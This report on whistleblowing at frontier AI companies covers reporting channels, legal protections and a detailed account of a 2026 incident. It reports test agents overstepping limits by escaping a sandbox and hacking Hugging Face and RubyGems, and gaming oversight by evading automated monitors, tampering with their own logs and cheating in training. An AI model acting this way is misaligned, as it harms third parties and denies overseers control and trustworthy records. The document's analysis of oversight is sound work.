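# Whistleblowing in AI Companies as a Source of Information on Catastrophic Risk

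## What counts as whistleblowing in an AI company?

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation, by a current or former member, to someone who can act on it. The term is familiar from nuclear plants, banks and government departments. More recently, people have begun to apply it to frontier AI companies, the few firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of these companies' staff and many outside researchers think the technology carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass death or comparable damage (statutes set their own thresholds). For example, a model might help a novice make a biological weapon, or might itself attack critical infrastructure with little human direction.

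Outsiders cannot easily judge how large that risk is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, safeguard and test most advanced models, especially those used only in-house. An insider, here meaning an employee, former employee, contractor or board member with non-public knowledge of a company's AI work, may know much more. Whether an insider who shares that knowledge is a whistleblower depends on what they disclose and to whom, and to some extent on the definition used.

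### The standard definition

Most researchers start from the definition in *Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985). Under this definition, whistleblowing is when current or former members of an organisation disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to people or bodies that may be able to do something about them.

In this definition, "members" includes people whose actions the organisation controls, so a contractor who rates a model's answers can qualify. An external evaluator, an outside organisation that a company lets test its models or examine its safety practices, fits less easily. The whistleblower must also lack the authority to stop the practice. A chief executive who cancels an unsafe launch is therefore not a whistleblower, but a director whom the rest of the board has outvoted could well be one. People whose duties include reporting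 problems can still be whistleblowers. Near and Miceli give the case of a Defense Department auditor who alleged that he was transferred against his will after reporting overcharging for aircraft parts. A safety tester whose managers don't want to hear the results is in much the same position.

"Illegitimate" is the broadest of the three adjectives. Near and Miceli, following the sociologist Max Weber, say that an organisation acts legitimately when its members and society accept that it has the authority to act in that way. The observer judges this first, and may be wrong, so the definition covers conduct that no statute forbids. However, the definition refers to practices, and an insider's worry about AI often concerns something that has not yet happened. *Leaks, Legislation and Freedom of Speech*, by Fasterling and Lewis, cites a definition from the anti-corruption organisation Transparency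 International that also covers this case, because it includes perceived wrongdoing "or the risk thereof".

Scholars have long disagreed about whether a report that stays inside the organisation counts. Jubb (1999), in *Whistleblowing*, argued for a narrow reading, in which whistleblowing is a public accusation, disloyal to the organisation, that a person freely chooses to make to an outside party, whatever the motive. Near and Miceli accept internal reports if they go to someone other than, or in addition to, the immediate supervisor, though they admit that nobody had yet shown that reports within the chain of command are different. *Whistleblowing: a broad definition and some issues for Australia* supports the broad reading on the practical ground that the vast majority of whistleblowers believed at first that telling someone inside would be enough to put the matter right.

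The broad reading, which includes internal reports, suits AI companies better. Many organisations have an internal channel for reporting concerns, such as a hotline or a route to the board. If a company is about to release a dangerous model, the people who receive those reports may be the only ones who can stop it in time. A definition that excluded internal reports would miss some of the most important disclosures.

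### Dissent, leaks, resignations and open letters

A researcher who argues in a meeting that the company should spend more of its computing power on safety work is dissenting. She accepts that the decision is the company's and wants it to choose better. Near and Miceli treat such suggestions as a form of dissidence other than whistleblowing. If she tells the board that managers dropped a test the company had promised to run, she is whistleblowing, because she alleges something illegitimate. The distinction is not always this clear, since employees can disagree about what is legitimate. One may regard releasing a model with strong hacking skills as an ordinary commercial decision, while another may think no company has the right to do it.

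Leaking is harder to separate from whistleblowing. Fasterling and Lewis describe leaking as passing confidential or unpublished information to someone else for any purpose, including money or political advantage. They doubt that motive distinguishes the two, since whistleblowers sometimes have private interests too. They suggest that the main difference may be that many countries legally protect whistleblowers in specified circumstances, whereas leaking is often unlawful and leakers usually hide their names. But anonymity does not rule out whistleblowing, since Near and Miceli count Deep Throat, the secret Watergate source, as a whistleblower. The content and the recipient are a better guide. An employee who sends a rival the design of an unreleased model has only leaked it, while one who anonymously sends a regulator a suppressed test result meets the 1985 definition.

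Martin (2015) points out that employees who leak anonymously avoid reprisals for as long as the secret holds, can stay in their jobs and go on collecting information, and draw attention to the documents rather than themselves. But anonymity makes them less credible, because a recipient who does not know the source cannot easily judge what the source could have seen.

A public resignation is not in itself whistleblowing. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished "exit", leaving an organisation, from "voice", speaking up about it, and Near and Miceli place whistleblowing under voice. An employee who resigns and says only that she has lost confidence in the company's approach to safety has made a public exit. Readers learn something useful, that a well-placed person is worried, but not what she saw. She becomes a whistleblower if she then describes a particular failed safeguard to someone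 who can act on it, even though she has already left.

A departing employee's statement may also be vague because of a contract. A non-disclosure agreement forbids sharing confidential information, and a non-disparagement clause forbids criticism even when it reveals nothing confidential. A lack of detail is therefore weak evidence that the employee had no details to give.

An open letter is a signed request or protest, and it does not necessarily disclose anything. In 2024, for example, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI risks, in which they mainly asked for the freedom to disclose. An open letter that revealed a concealed accident would also be whistleblowing.

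### How a model gets from training to release

What an insider could disclose depends on which part of a model's development he or she works on. A frontier model is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections between its units. Training a model means adjusting these strengths, which are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides development into stages, which overlap in practice.

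Developers and data workers collect, clean and label the training data, sometimes under cross-border contracts. In pre-training, engineers train a neural network on that data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips that may belong to another company. The model then has broad knowledge but is not yet fit for use. In post-training, researchers refine it with chosen examples and with rewards for good answers, and human raters supply many of the judgements. The researchers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. Other staff then combine the model with filters, a user interface and software tools to make a product.

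Safety and evaluation teams test what harm the model could do and whether its safeguards hold. Some companies also give access to external evaluators, such as the non-profit METR or the British and American governments' AI testing bodies.

Companies may use a model for their own work before releasing it to the public, or without ever releasing it. This is called internal deployment. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic made an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview model available to staff from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. The work these models do can be sensitive. For instance, OpenAI's researchers have used its coding system Codex to monitor and debug the training of Codex itself.

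Definitions of internal deployment also vary. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues (2025) define it as making a system available only within the company that develops it. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) object that this leaves out models that the public can also use but that do privileged work in-house, such as generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. The objection is persuasive for whistleblowing because a company may run a public model internally with fewer safety filters or wider access, and only its staff would know how it behaves under those conditions.

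The last two stages are release, which the company's leadership decides on, and monitoring, in which staff study how people use the product and fix faults that testing missed.

### What an insider might know

Several kinds of knowledge bear on catastrophic risk. The most obvious is the result of a dangerous-capability test, which measures whether a model can, for example, help make a weapon or break into computer systems. Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws on its own. In April 2026 it gave access only to a small set of cybersecurity partners, saying that wide availability would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. If another company found the same capability in its model and kept it secret, an employee who knew would have very important information.

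Safeguards can fail without anyone outside the company noticing. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, a METR staff member, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. If a company has no such outside tester, its own engineers may be the only people who know that a monitor misses what it should catch.

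Weak security around model weights is a separate problem, because anyone who copies the weights has the model and can train away its safety measures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, lists insider-threat detection and access controls among the practices that leading developers may or may not have in place. Outsiders cannot tell which developers have them, but an engineer who finds that he can copy an unreleased model to a private drive without setting off an alarm knows that his company lacks effective controls.

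Whistleblowing can also concern incidents that a company does not report. For example, a model working on a company's code might get around the software that monitors it, and the team might shut it down, but a manager might decide to tell nobody. Some laws now set reporting deadlines. According to Delaney and colleagues, California gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but only 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of being killed or badly hurt. A regulator cannot enforce these deadlines if it does not know that an incident happened.

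Finally, a company may depart from its own published safety policy, which sets out what it will test for and what it will do about the results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the example of releasing a model without following the protocol in the policy. Outsiders can't tell from reading the policy whether the company followed it, but the people who were supposed to run the tests can.

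### Dangerous but not illegal

A protected disclosure is a report that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making. Such punishment is called retaliation, and it includes dismissal, demotion, threats and subtler measures. Legislators wrote most of these protections with crime and regulatory breaches in mind, which is a problem for AI employees. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes the typical case as an employee who notices that the employer is breaking the law and tells the authorities.

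*Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, by the lawyers Bullock and Arnold (2025), describes a hypothetical case in which a company creates a serious danger without clearly breaking the law. A routine safety test of the company's new leading model shows that a user who got past its safeguards, which would take a bit of effort, could have it plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from rivals, the company adds protections that its employees consider easy to defeat, and misrepresents the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold concede that an enterprising prosecutor might win a conviction after a disaster, since some American criminal laws are very broad, but whether the company has broken the law before any disaster occurs is highly uncertain. When they wrote, in June 2025, it was also doubtful that an employee would have had any remedy if the company fired her for reporting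 the results confidentially to a government agency.

Conversely, a statute about law-breaking fits some reports well enough even though nobody's life is at stake. For example, an employee who reports that a company trained a model on pirated books is alleging a breach of law.

New technology tends to produce gaps like this. Bullock and Arnold note that the file-sharing service Napster started in 1999, and the Supreme Court was still deciding whether its successors were legal in 2005. Lawmakers can close the gap by protecting reports of danger even when no law has been broken, as they have for some workers, such as railway employees who report hazardous conditions. But danger is harder to prove than illegality. American law often requires a "substantial and specific danger", and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that AI risks may not meet that description, because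 their nature and timing are hard to determine in advance and experts' assessments differ widely. For example, a tester may be able to show that a model gives good advice on growing a pathogen, but not who will ask for it or when.

One remedy is a test of reasonable belief, under which the law protects a person who had good grounds for a report even if it proves mistaken. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites a proposal to apply this test to the belief that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That would cover dangers of uncertain probability, which include most of the dangers in question. It would also protect some people who raise false alarms, and Bullock and Arnold warn that too broad a law could let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors.

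New laws also move the boundary between dangerous and illegal conduct. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* said that a release that breached a company's own safety policy might not violate any existing law. California has since passed an act that, as Delaney and colleagues explain, requires developers to comply with the risk plans they publish but sets no minimum standard for those plans. An employee there may now be able to report a breach of law if her company skips a test that its plan promised, but if the plan never mentioned the test, she would still have to argue that skipping it was dangerous.

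## Do insiders see the danger first?

The case for relying on insiders rests on an argument about who learns of a danger first. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evidence that a model is dangerous usually arises while a company is training it, testing it or using it in-house.
2. The company decides how much of that evidence to publish, and often has reasons to withhold some of it.
3. Therefore the company's staff often hold the earliest evidence of danger, and outsiders will get it early only if the company or someone inside it chooses to share it.

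Stix and colleagues defend the first premise in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a paper written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They expect companies to use their most advanced systems in-house first, including for research on the next generation of models. If anyone sees a model misbehave during this work, it will be the company's employees.

Their report also supports the premise about secrecy, since they find hardly any rules governing internal deployment. Without such rules, a company can mostly choose what to tell people. It may have good reasons for silence, since publishing an unrepaired software flaw helps attackers and a half-finished investigation can mislead people. But it can just as easily keep quiet because it fears lawsuits or wants to release a model on schedule, and outsiders usually cannot tell its reason.

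The premises show that the evidence is inside the company, but the conclusion does not quite follow, because the evidence may be in a log that nobody has opened. Employees can blow the whistle only if they have noticed the evidence and have some idea of what it means. The best-documented test of whether employees notice and understand such evidence is an incident at OpenAI in 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident: who knew what

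In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which work through many steps using software tools with little human direction, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research prototype for internal use only. Customers would never have come across it, so the first premise fits this case well.

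Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives "months before" the agents' escape to say that they worried about poor monitoring of the newest models during testing. The New York Times reported this on 29 September 2026 in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, which The Straits Times and DT Next also carried. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The reporters saw messages from this exchange, so there is good evidence for the warning, but the claim that the company added no security measures afterwards rests on the workers' account. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, said that the company took all such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them.

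The next evidence came from the agents' behaviour. OpenAI reconstructed the events in a technical report published on 26 August. On 12 May an agent left a message for other agents on an internal software service, and others soon did the same, although most of them should have been working in isolation. In late May an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board. The team also saw agents reaching the internet, which they should not have been able to do.

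On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and to the message board, and those on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

The agents' activity then overwhelmed the software service, which failed late on 4 July. Security staff investigated the next day, found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, and took it offline. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. The leaders responsible for this response did not know about the message board or grasp why the agents' communication mattered, even though some of their colleagues had seen the board in May and others in June.

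By 8 July the agents had reached the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but it did not yet know whose system it was. OpenAI did not know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the attacker had affected any of its own data.

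Two days later, another alarm flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among the files that the agents had collected, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled some during its own investigation. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) identifies this as the moment when OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. The company announced its role on 21 July.

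Outsiders then waited five weeks for a full account. On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. When it published the report, OpenAI admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Sabin (2026) wrote more bluntly in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

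The report left a good deal out. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that it contained essentially none of the employees' reasoning. It records that the staff on call let the evaluation continue on 27 June, but not why. The public learned of the two employees' emails only a month later, when the New York Times described them. In *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, Constantin (2026) reports that twenty Democratic members of Congress wrote a letter in October, after OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, pointing out that the company had not mentioned the emails when it answered an earlier congressional letter on 31 August.

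### How well the argument survives the test

OpenAI's staff had evidence of the agents' behaviour more than six weeks before the attack and about seven weeks before Hugging Face announced it. Metz and Stone, who covered the report for Bloomberg, also stress that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were getting onto the internet. Anyone outside the company who had known this on 27 June, when staff decided to let the evaluation run, would have had two weeks to object. On this evidence, insiders were the first to see at least the early signs of the danger.

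The emails are harder to judge because they concerned a general weakness in monitoring, not this particular set of agents. Nobody has published their date either, so we do not know whether the writers had heard about the events of May. In any large company, some people will be worried about something at any given time. After an accident, journalists look for the warnings that match it, and the warnings that came to nothing go unreported, so two emails that look prescient in September may not have stood out in spring.

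Still, some evidence suggests that the two employees had found a real fault. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in October that it had replayed the incident through its new monitoring systems, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This is a fairly easy test, because engineers who build a monitor after an accident know what behaviour to look for. But the result suggests that better monitoring of the sort the employees had asked for could have given the company time to act.

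The two employees' complaint was also not isolated. Two OpenAI employees told the New York Times that workers had raised concerns about testing for months, and that the company had dismissed them or acted too slowly. OpenAI disputes the general picture, and it has sometimes acted on such concerns. In late September it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its own researchers had raised. In that case, too, the evidence came from inside the company before release, but nobody had to take it outside the company.

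### What outsiders found first

The strongest evidence against the argument comes from other things that OpenAI's agents did in the same months. On 11 May, agents began flooding RubyGems, a community-run service for sharing code written in the language Ruby. The service had to suspend new registrations for four days. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) recounts that on 12 May a member of the RubyGems security team publicly described a major attack, about two weeks before the earliest internal sighting that OpenAI has reported.

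The RubyGems team could see the attack but not who was behind it. Four months later, in September, three researchers from the Nightingale Collective, a small AI safety non-profit, traced it to OpenAI. One of their clues was that hundreds of the uploaded packages had "oai" in their names or listed it as their author. Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* reports that OpenAI confirmed the finding after the researchers shared it with the company. OpenAI said its agents had used the service to do benign tasks and retrieve public information. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, the Nightingale Collective understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible.

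Earlier that month, the Nightingale Collective had similarly found that OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a little-known German wiki for programmers, apparently in May. The agents had used the wiki to exchange tips on getting around their restrictions.

In *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller said he had found evidence of agents taking over two users' accounts and probing Hugging Face as early as 13 May. He and others who reviewed the evidence stressed that it did not show an actual breach at that point. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but researchers told Reuters that the probing seemed to go beyond what the company had described in August.

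Whistleblowers could have revealed these incidents only if somebody at OpenAI knew about them. Willison sets out two possibilities for RubyGems. Either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own records, even after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it knew about the attack and chose not to tell the victims. In the second case, a whistleblower could have told RubyGems months earlier. Two people familiar with the matter gave Reuters some support for the first possibility, saying that employees realised their AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective had found the attack. The New York Times also reported that a later review at OpenAI found cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had detected when they happened.

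Insiders do not always see the danger first, and sometimes they do not see it at all. But each of these incidents left traces on a website that outsiders could inspect. Many dangers that insiders might report would leave no such traces, such as a failed safety test that the developer keeps quiet.

The public can count only the incidents that outsiders found or companies admitted, so any comparison of insiders with outsiders also leaves out whatever only insiders knew. One disputed figure suggests that the omission could be large. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports that California alleges, in a lawsuit filed in November, that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents in testing, but made only 27 public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these were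 cases the company itself reported, not separately confirmed cyberattacks. If the allegation is correct, OpenAI's staff knew of roughly twice as many unpublished incidents as published ones.

### Compartmentalised work

An engineer who maintains the sandbox, a researcher who trains the model and an executive who sets the release date are all insiders, but each sees only part of what is going on. In the Hugging Face case, the company as a whole had all the relevant information by early July, but the people who decided whether to restart the evaluations did not. An employee who knew about the message board might reasonably have assumed that those people were fully informed.

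How much an ordinary employee can see varies between companies and over time. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who said that anyone with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects. Some employees thought this was dangerous and, starting before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, told top leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get hold of sensitive information fairly easily. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, OpenAI responded that its most sensitive projects are in separate systems with restricted access and that the shared code repository does not contain the models' weights.

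Both accounts could be true. If so, many employees saw a wide range of ordinary research but very little of the most sensitive projects, where a catastrophic risk would be most likely to appear.

OpenAI has strong reasons to restrict access further. In October federal agents arrested one of its engineers, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. In August a senior executive had already moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto improving its security, according to one of the people who spoke to Reuters. Stricter access makes it harder for a spy to steal a model, but it also leaves fewer honest employees in a position to notice a skipped test. A company could reduce this problem by giving a few people with safety duties access across projects, but it would then rely heavily on them.

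People outside the company may hold some of the knowledge. Engadget notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all reported escapes caused by a configuration error by Irregular, an outside firm that tests models for them. In a case like that, the first person to see the mistake may well work for the contractor and may know little about the model.

### Results that can mean several things

An employee with full access still has to interpret what she sees. The decision of 27 June looks poor now, but a test of hacking ability is meant to produce hacking, and the staff on call had to judge whether this hacking went too far. The signs in May were odder and looked less serious, and some of the agents that broke the rules were doing routine office tasks such as filling in spreadsheets. Wiedermann-Moeller argues that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had caught the May activity. That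 may be right, but someone who saw only the May activity would have needed imagination to predict a break-in at another company.

Rule-breaking by a model is also hard to define. Models often complete tasks in ways their designers did not intend, and OpenAI points out in its technical report that such shortcuts can be exactly what a developer wants from an intelligent agent. People would soon stop listening to a researcher who reported every shortcut. But some shortcuts are early versions of more dangerous behaviour. When OpenAI reviewed its training records after the incident, it found that cheating had become more common during the training that contributed to the model, and that training had sometimes rewarded it.

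It is also hard to know how far a test result applies elsewhere. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the infrastructure around it during the same hacking evaluation, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. An employee who leaked only the raw result would therefore exaggerate the risk from ChatGPT. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running without those protections, so a company that published only the lower figure would understate the risk from such agents. The raw result is often more relevant to dangers that arise inside the company.

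Even people who have studied the incident closely disagree about what it means. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" but also an outlier that required a rare combination of circumstances. Mowshowitz thinks the company is treating it as a fairly ordinary engineering problem, when it is not ordinary at all.

An insider's evidence still has value, but some parts of it deserve more trust than others. An employee who says that agents reached the internet in late May, and that the evaluations continued, is reporting facts that others can check against records. If she adds that the next model will cause a disaster, she is making a forecast, and working at the company gives her only a modest advantage over a well-informed outsider.

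### Fewer human witnesses

The argument from privileged knowledge assumes that people do the work, which is becoming less true. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The figure is less precise than it looks because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and humans still supervised the work that Claude led. But an engineer who approves forty pieces of training code written by a model may not know what each one is for, as they would if they had written it themselves.

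*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers illegal seizures of power, which have historically required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems could do the same work, a small group at the head of a company or a government might not need that cooperation. The same reasoning applies to smaller abuses. A manager who wants to drop an inconvenient safety test today probably has to tell the people who run it, and any of them could report him. If a model runs the test, he may only have to change an instruction.

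Automation also increases the amount of behaviour that someone would have to watch. OpenAI's investigation after the incident covered millions of records of models at work, far more than its staff could read, so it used other AI systems to search them. Software of this kind can be good at detecting problems. Automatic monitoring raised the alarm at OpenAI on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, and Hugging Face says it detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. In June, however, automatic monitoring could not overrule the people who thought the evaluation should continue.

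Automated monitoring has weaknesses too. According to Metz and Stone, a separate assessment by the non-profits METR and Redwood Research found that the agents tried to avoid automated security checks but seemed to put less effort into hiding from humans. OpenAI also found that its models had sometimes tried to tamper with the records of their own work. A company that replaced its human observers with software would therefore rely on the oversight these agents seemed to try harder to evade, and on records they might have altered.

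OpenAI has since decided to involve people more, by having its systems automatically page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous or acts against its instructions. The change is meant to stop incidents sooner, but it would also mean that several employees know about each serious incident within minutes. The number of witnesses will depend on the company's threshold for an alert and on whether it keeps sending alerts to people rather than to another model.

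## What routes can the information take?

An employee who has noticed a danger must decide whom to tell. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of recipient: someone at the employer, a government body, and anyone else, often a journalist. The choice affects how soon someone can act, what they can force the company to do, and how much the employee risks.

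In a hypothetical case, a company has promised in its published safety policy to test, before every release, whether the new model could help someone make a biological weapon. A biologist on the testing team discovers that her colleagues ran the test on an early version, and that engineers have since retrained the model to be better at laboratory science. Nobody has repeated the test, and the release is two weeks away.

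### Telling someone inside the company

She would probably start with her manager or the safety team. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) tells staff that ordinary working discussions are often the best place for safety concerns, because judging them takes a lot of context. This is reasonable, since her manager knows what the test is for and may be able to have it repeated within days. But if someone else sets the release date, he can only pass her concern up. She also has no anonymity. This route often fails because the people who hear the concern understand it and still put the schedule first, as OpenAI's executives appear to have done with the two employees' emails.

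Her next option is an anonymous internal channel. OpenAI has had a 24-hour Integrity Line since April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). Its Compliance team runs the line and can exchange messages with a reporter without learning who she is. Anthropic uses an outside reporting tool called NAVEX, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI insiders. These tools can hide her name, but her managers can still narrow down who wrote the report from what it says, for example if only three people know that nobody repeated the test.

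OpenAI's response to a report depends on how the company classifies it. For misconduct, an investigator gathers documents and interviews people, and the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. For an "AI safety concern", the Compliance team and subject experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation.

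The biologist's report could count as either a safety concern or misconduct. OpenAI lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework, its published safety policy, as a safety concern, and intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. If she writes that the model may be dangerous, she may only be told that senior people have considered the matter. She has a better claim to an investigation if she writes that managers knowingly skipped a required test. An employee who does not know this distinction could easily choose the weaker wording.

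The board of directors has the most power of any internal recipient, since it can postpone the release and dismiss the chief executive, but the report may never reach it. OpenAI's Compliance team is allowed to pass a safety concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but it does not have to. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that the policy gives a reporter who disagrees with the outcome no appeal and no direct path to that committee. She could write to a director herself, but she would probably have to give her name to be believed, and the director would probably ask management for the facts.

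Other internal bodies are weaker. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine companies by a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks, urges OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. The index also describes it as unclear whether any internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

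### What the companies' policies promise

The policies of five large American developers differ most in how much outsiders can read. The table combines the text of OpenAI's policy with findings from AIWI and the Future of Life Institute, whose evidence goes up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Is the policy public? | Who may use it | Subjects | Who investigates | Does it forbid retaliation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
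| OpenAI | Yes, in full | Employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services; former staff where EU law requires it | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Compliance and subject experts for safety; Compliance, Employee Relations or Security for misconduct | Yes |
| Anthropic | In part | Employees and directors, and apparently research partners | Breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy; a private policy covers other matters | The Responsible Scaling Officer receives reports | Yes |
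| Google DeepMind | No, but Google's code of conduct is | Employees and the extended workforce | Breaches of the code; also AI safety commitments, judging by its survey answers | The index names no one | Yes, in the code |
| Meta | No, only a summary | Staff and, judging by its survey answers, former staff, contractors and suppliers | Legal and policy breaches; Meta is developing a procedure for catastrophic risk | Compliance and Legal; under the new procedure, reports would also go to the Chief AI Officer | Yes, in its code of conduct |
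| xAI | No | Employees | Unpublished, though xAI says staff may tell agencies about imminent threats to public safety | An overseer whom the index does not name | Yes, by its own account |

Anthropic published part of its policy fairly recently. In a November survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it still described the policy as non-public. The published part would serve the biologist well, because it covers breaches such as a skipped test. A colleague with a concern that the Responsible Scaling Policy does not mention would have to rely on the private policy. In an earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), xAI said it kept its policy secret because the policy applies only to xAI employees. This is a poor reason, since people deciding whether to work there may also want to read it.

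The Future of Life Institute also scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, such as whether it protects honest mistakes. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The order of the top three means little. The institute counts companies' survey answers as well as published text, which is how Google came out ahead of OpenAI, whose 13-page policy is public. It also gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy describes it. Full marks there would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6. A zero may also mean only that the institute had no information, so xAI's policy could be better than its score suggests.

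All five companies scored zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work, for example by tracking outcomes, appeals and cases of retaliation. Other industries are more open about such data. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page calling for whistleblowing policies to be published, cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether anyone uses an AI company's hotline or what happens to those who do.

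AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders suggest that many do not know or understand their company's system. One respondent to its anonymous survey found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures, and a former insider said managers automatically learned which of their staff had taken the whistleblowing training. AIWI does not say how many people gave each answer, and those who respond to a whistleblowing group may be unusually distrustful. But even a few such cases matter if someone who stays quiet is the only person who knows about a skipped test.

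### Going to the authorities

The biologist does not have to wait for her company's answer. Under OpenAI's policy, for instance, she could go to a government agency without telling the company first. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that if she works in California, she can take her evidence to the state's attorney general or to a federal authority. The European Commission has an online tool for such reports.

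An attorney general can demand documents and sue. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it fails to follow its own published safety framework. A company with revenue of $5 billion a year takes in that much in under two hours, so a lawsuit and the resulting publicity probably worry executives more than the fine.

Time is the main difficulty. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) cite the European standard as good practice, under which an authority acknowledges a report within seven days and gives substantive feedback within three months. By then the biologist's model could have been on sale for about 11 weeks. To stop the release, an official would have to understand the evidence at once and probably persuade a judge. Ganz and Koch say a good law should require agencies to have technical AI expertise, a way to receive anonymous reports, and a way to keep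 identities confidential. These are recommendations, so an employee can't assume that a particular agency already meets them.

In a survey quoted by Wilson and colleagues, one employee said they had not known of any government channel for reporting concerns, and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement.

Staff can also take information to a legislator. A single member of Congress can write to a company and publish the letter, and a committee can subpoena documents or witnesses, but neither can order a company to repeat a test. In August 2024 Senator Grassley, a Republican, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the company's employment contracts (Grassley, 2024). He had obtained a letter that whistleblowers had sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. OpenAI's policy now names Congress among the outside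 authorities that staff may approach. The whistleblower's anonymity depends largely on the discretion of the legislator's office. The legislator may not notice if the company gives an incomplete answer, as when OpenAI left the two employees' emails out of its reply to Congress in August 2026.

### Going to the press or the public

Journalists cannot compel a company to do anything, but they can ask other employees whether the story is true, ask the company about it before the release date, and publish it. Reporters usually promise to protect their sources' names, but the company can still check who opened the relevant files. One AI employee in the survey thought anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for urgent and significant concerns.

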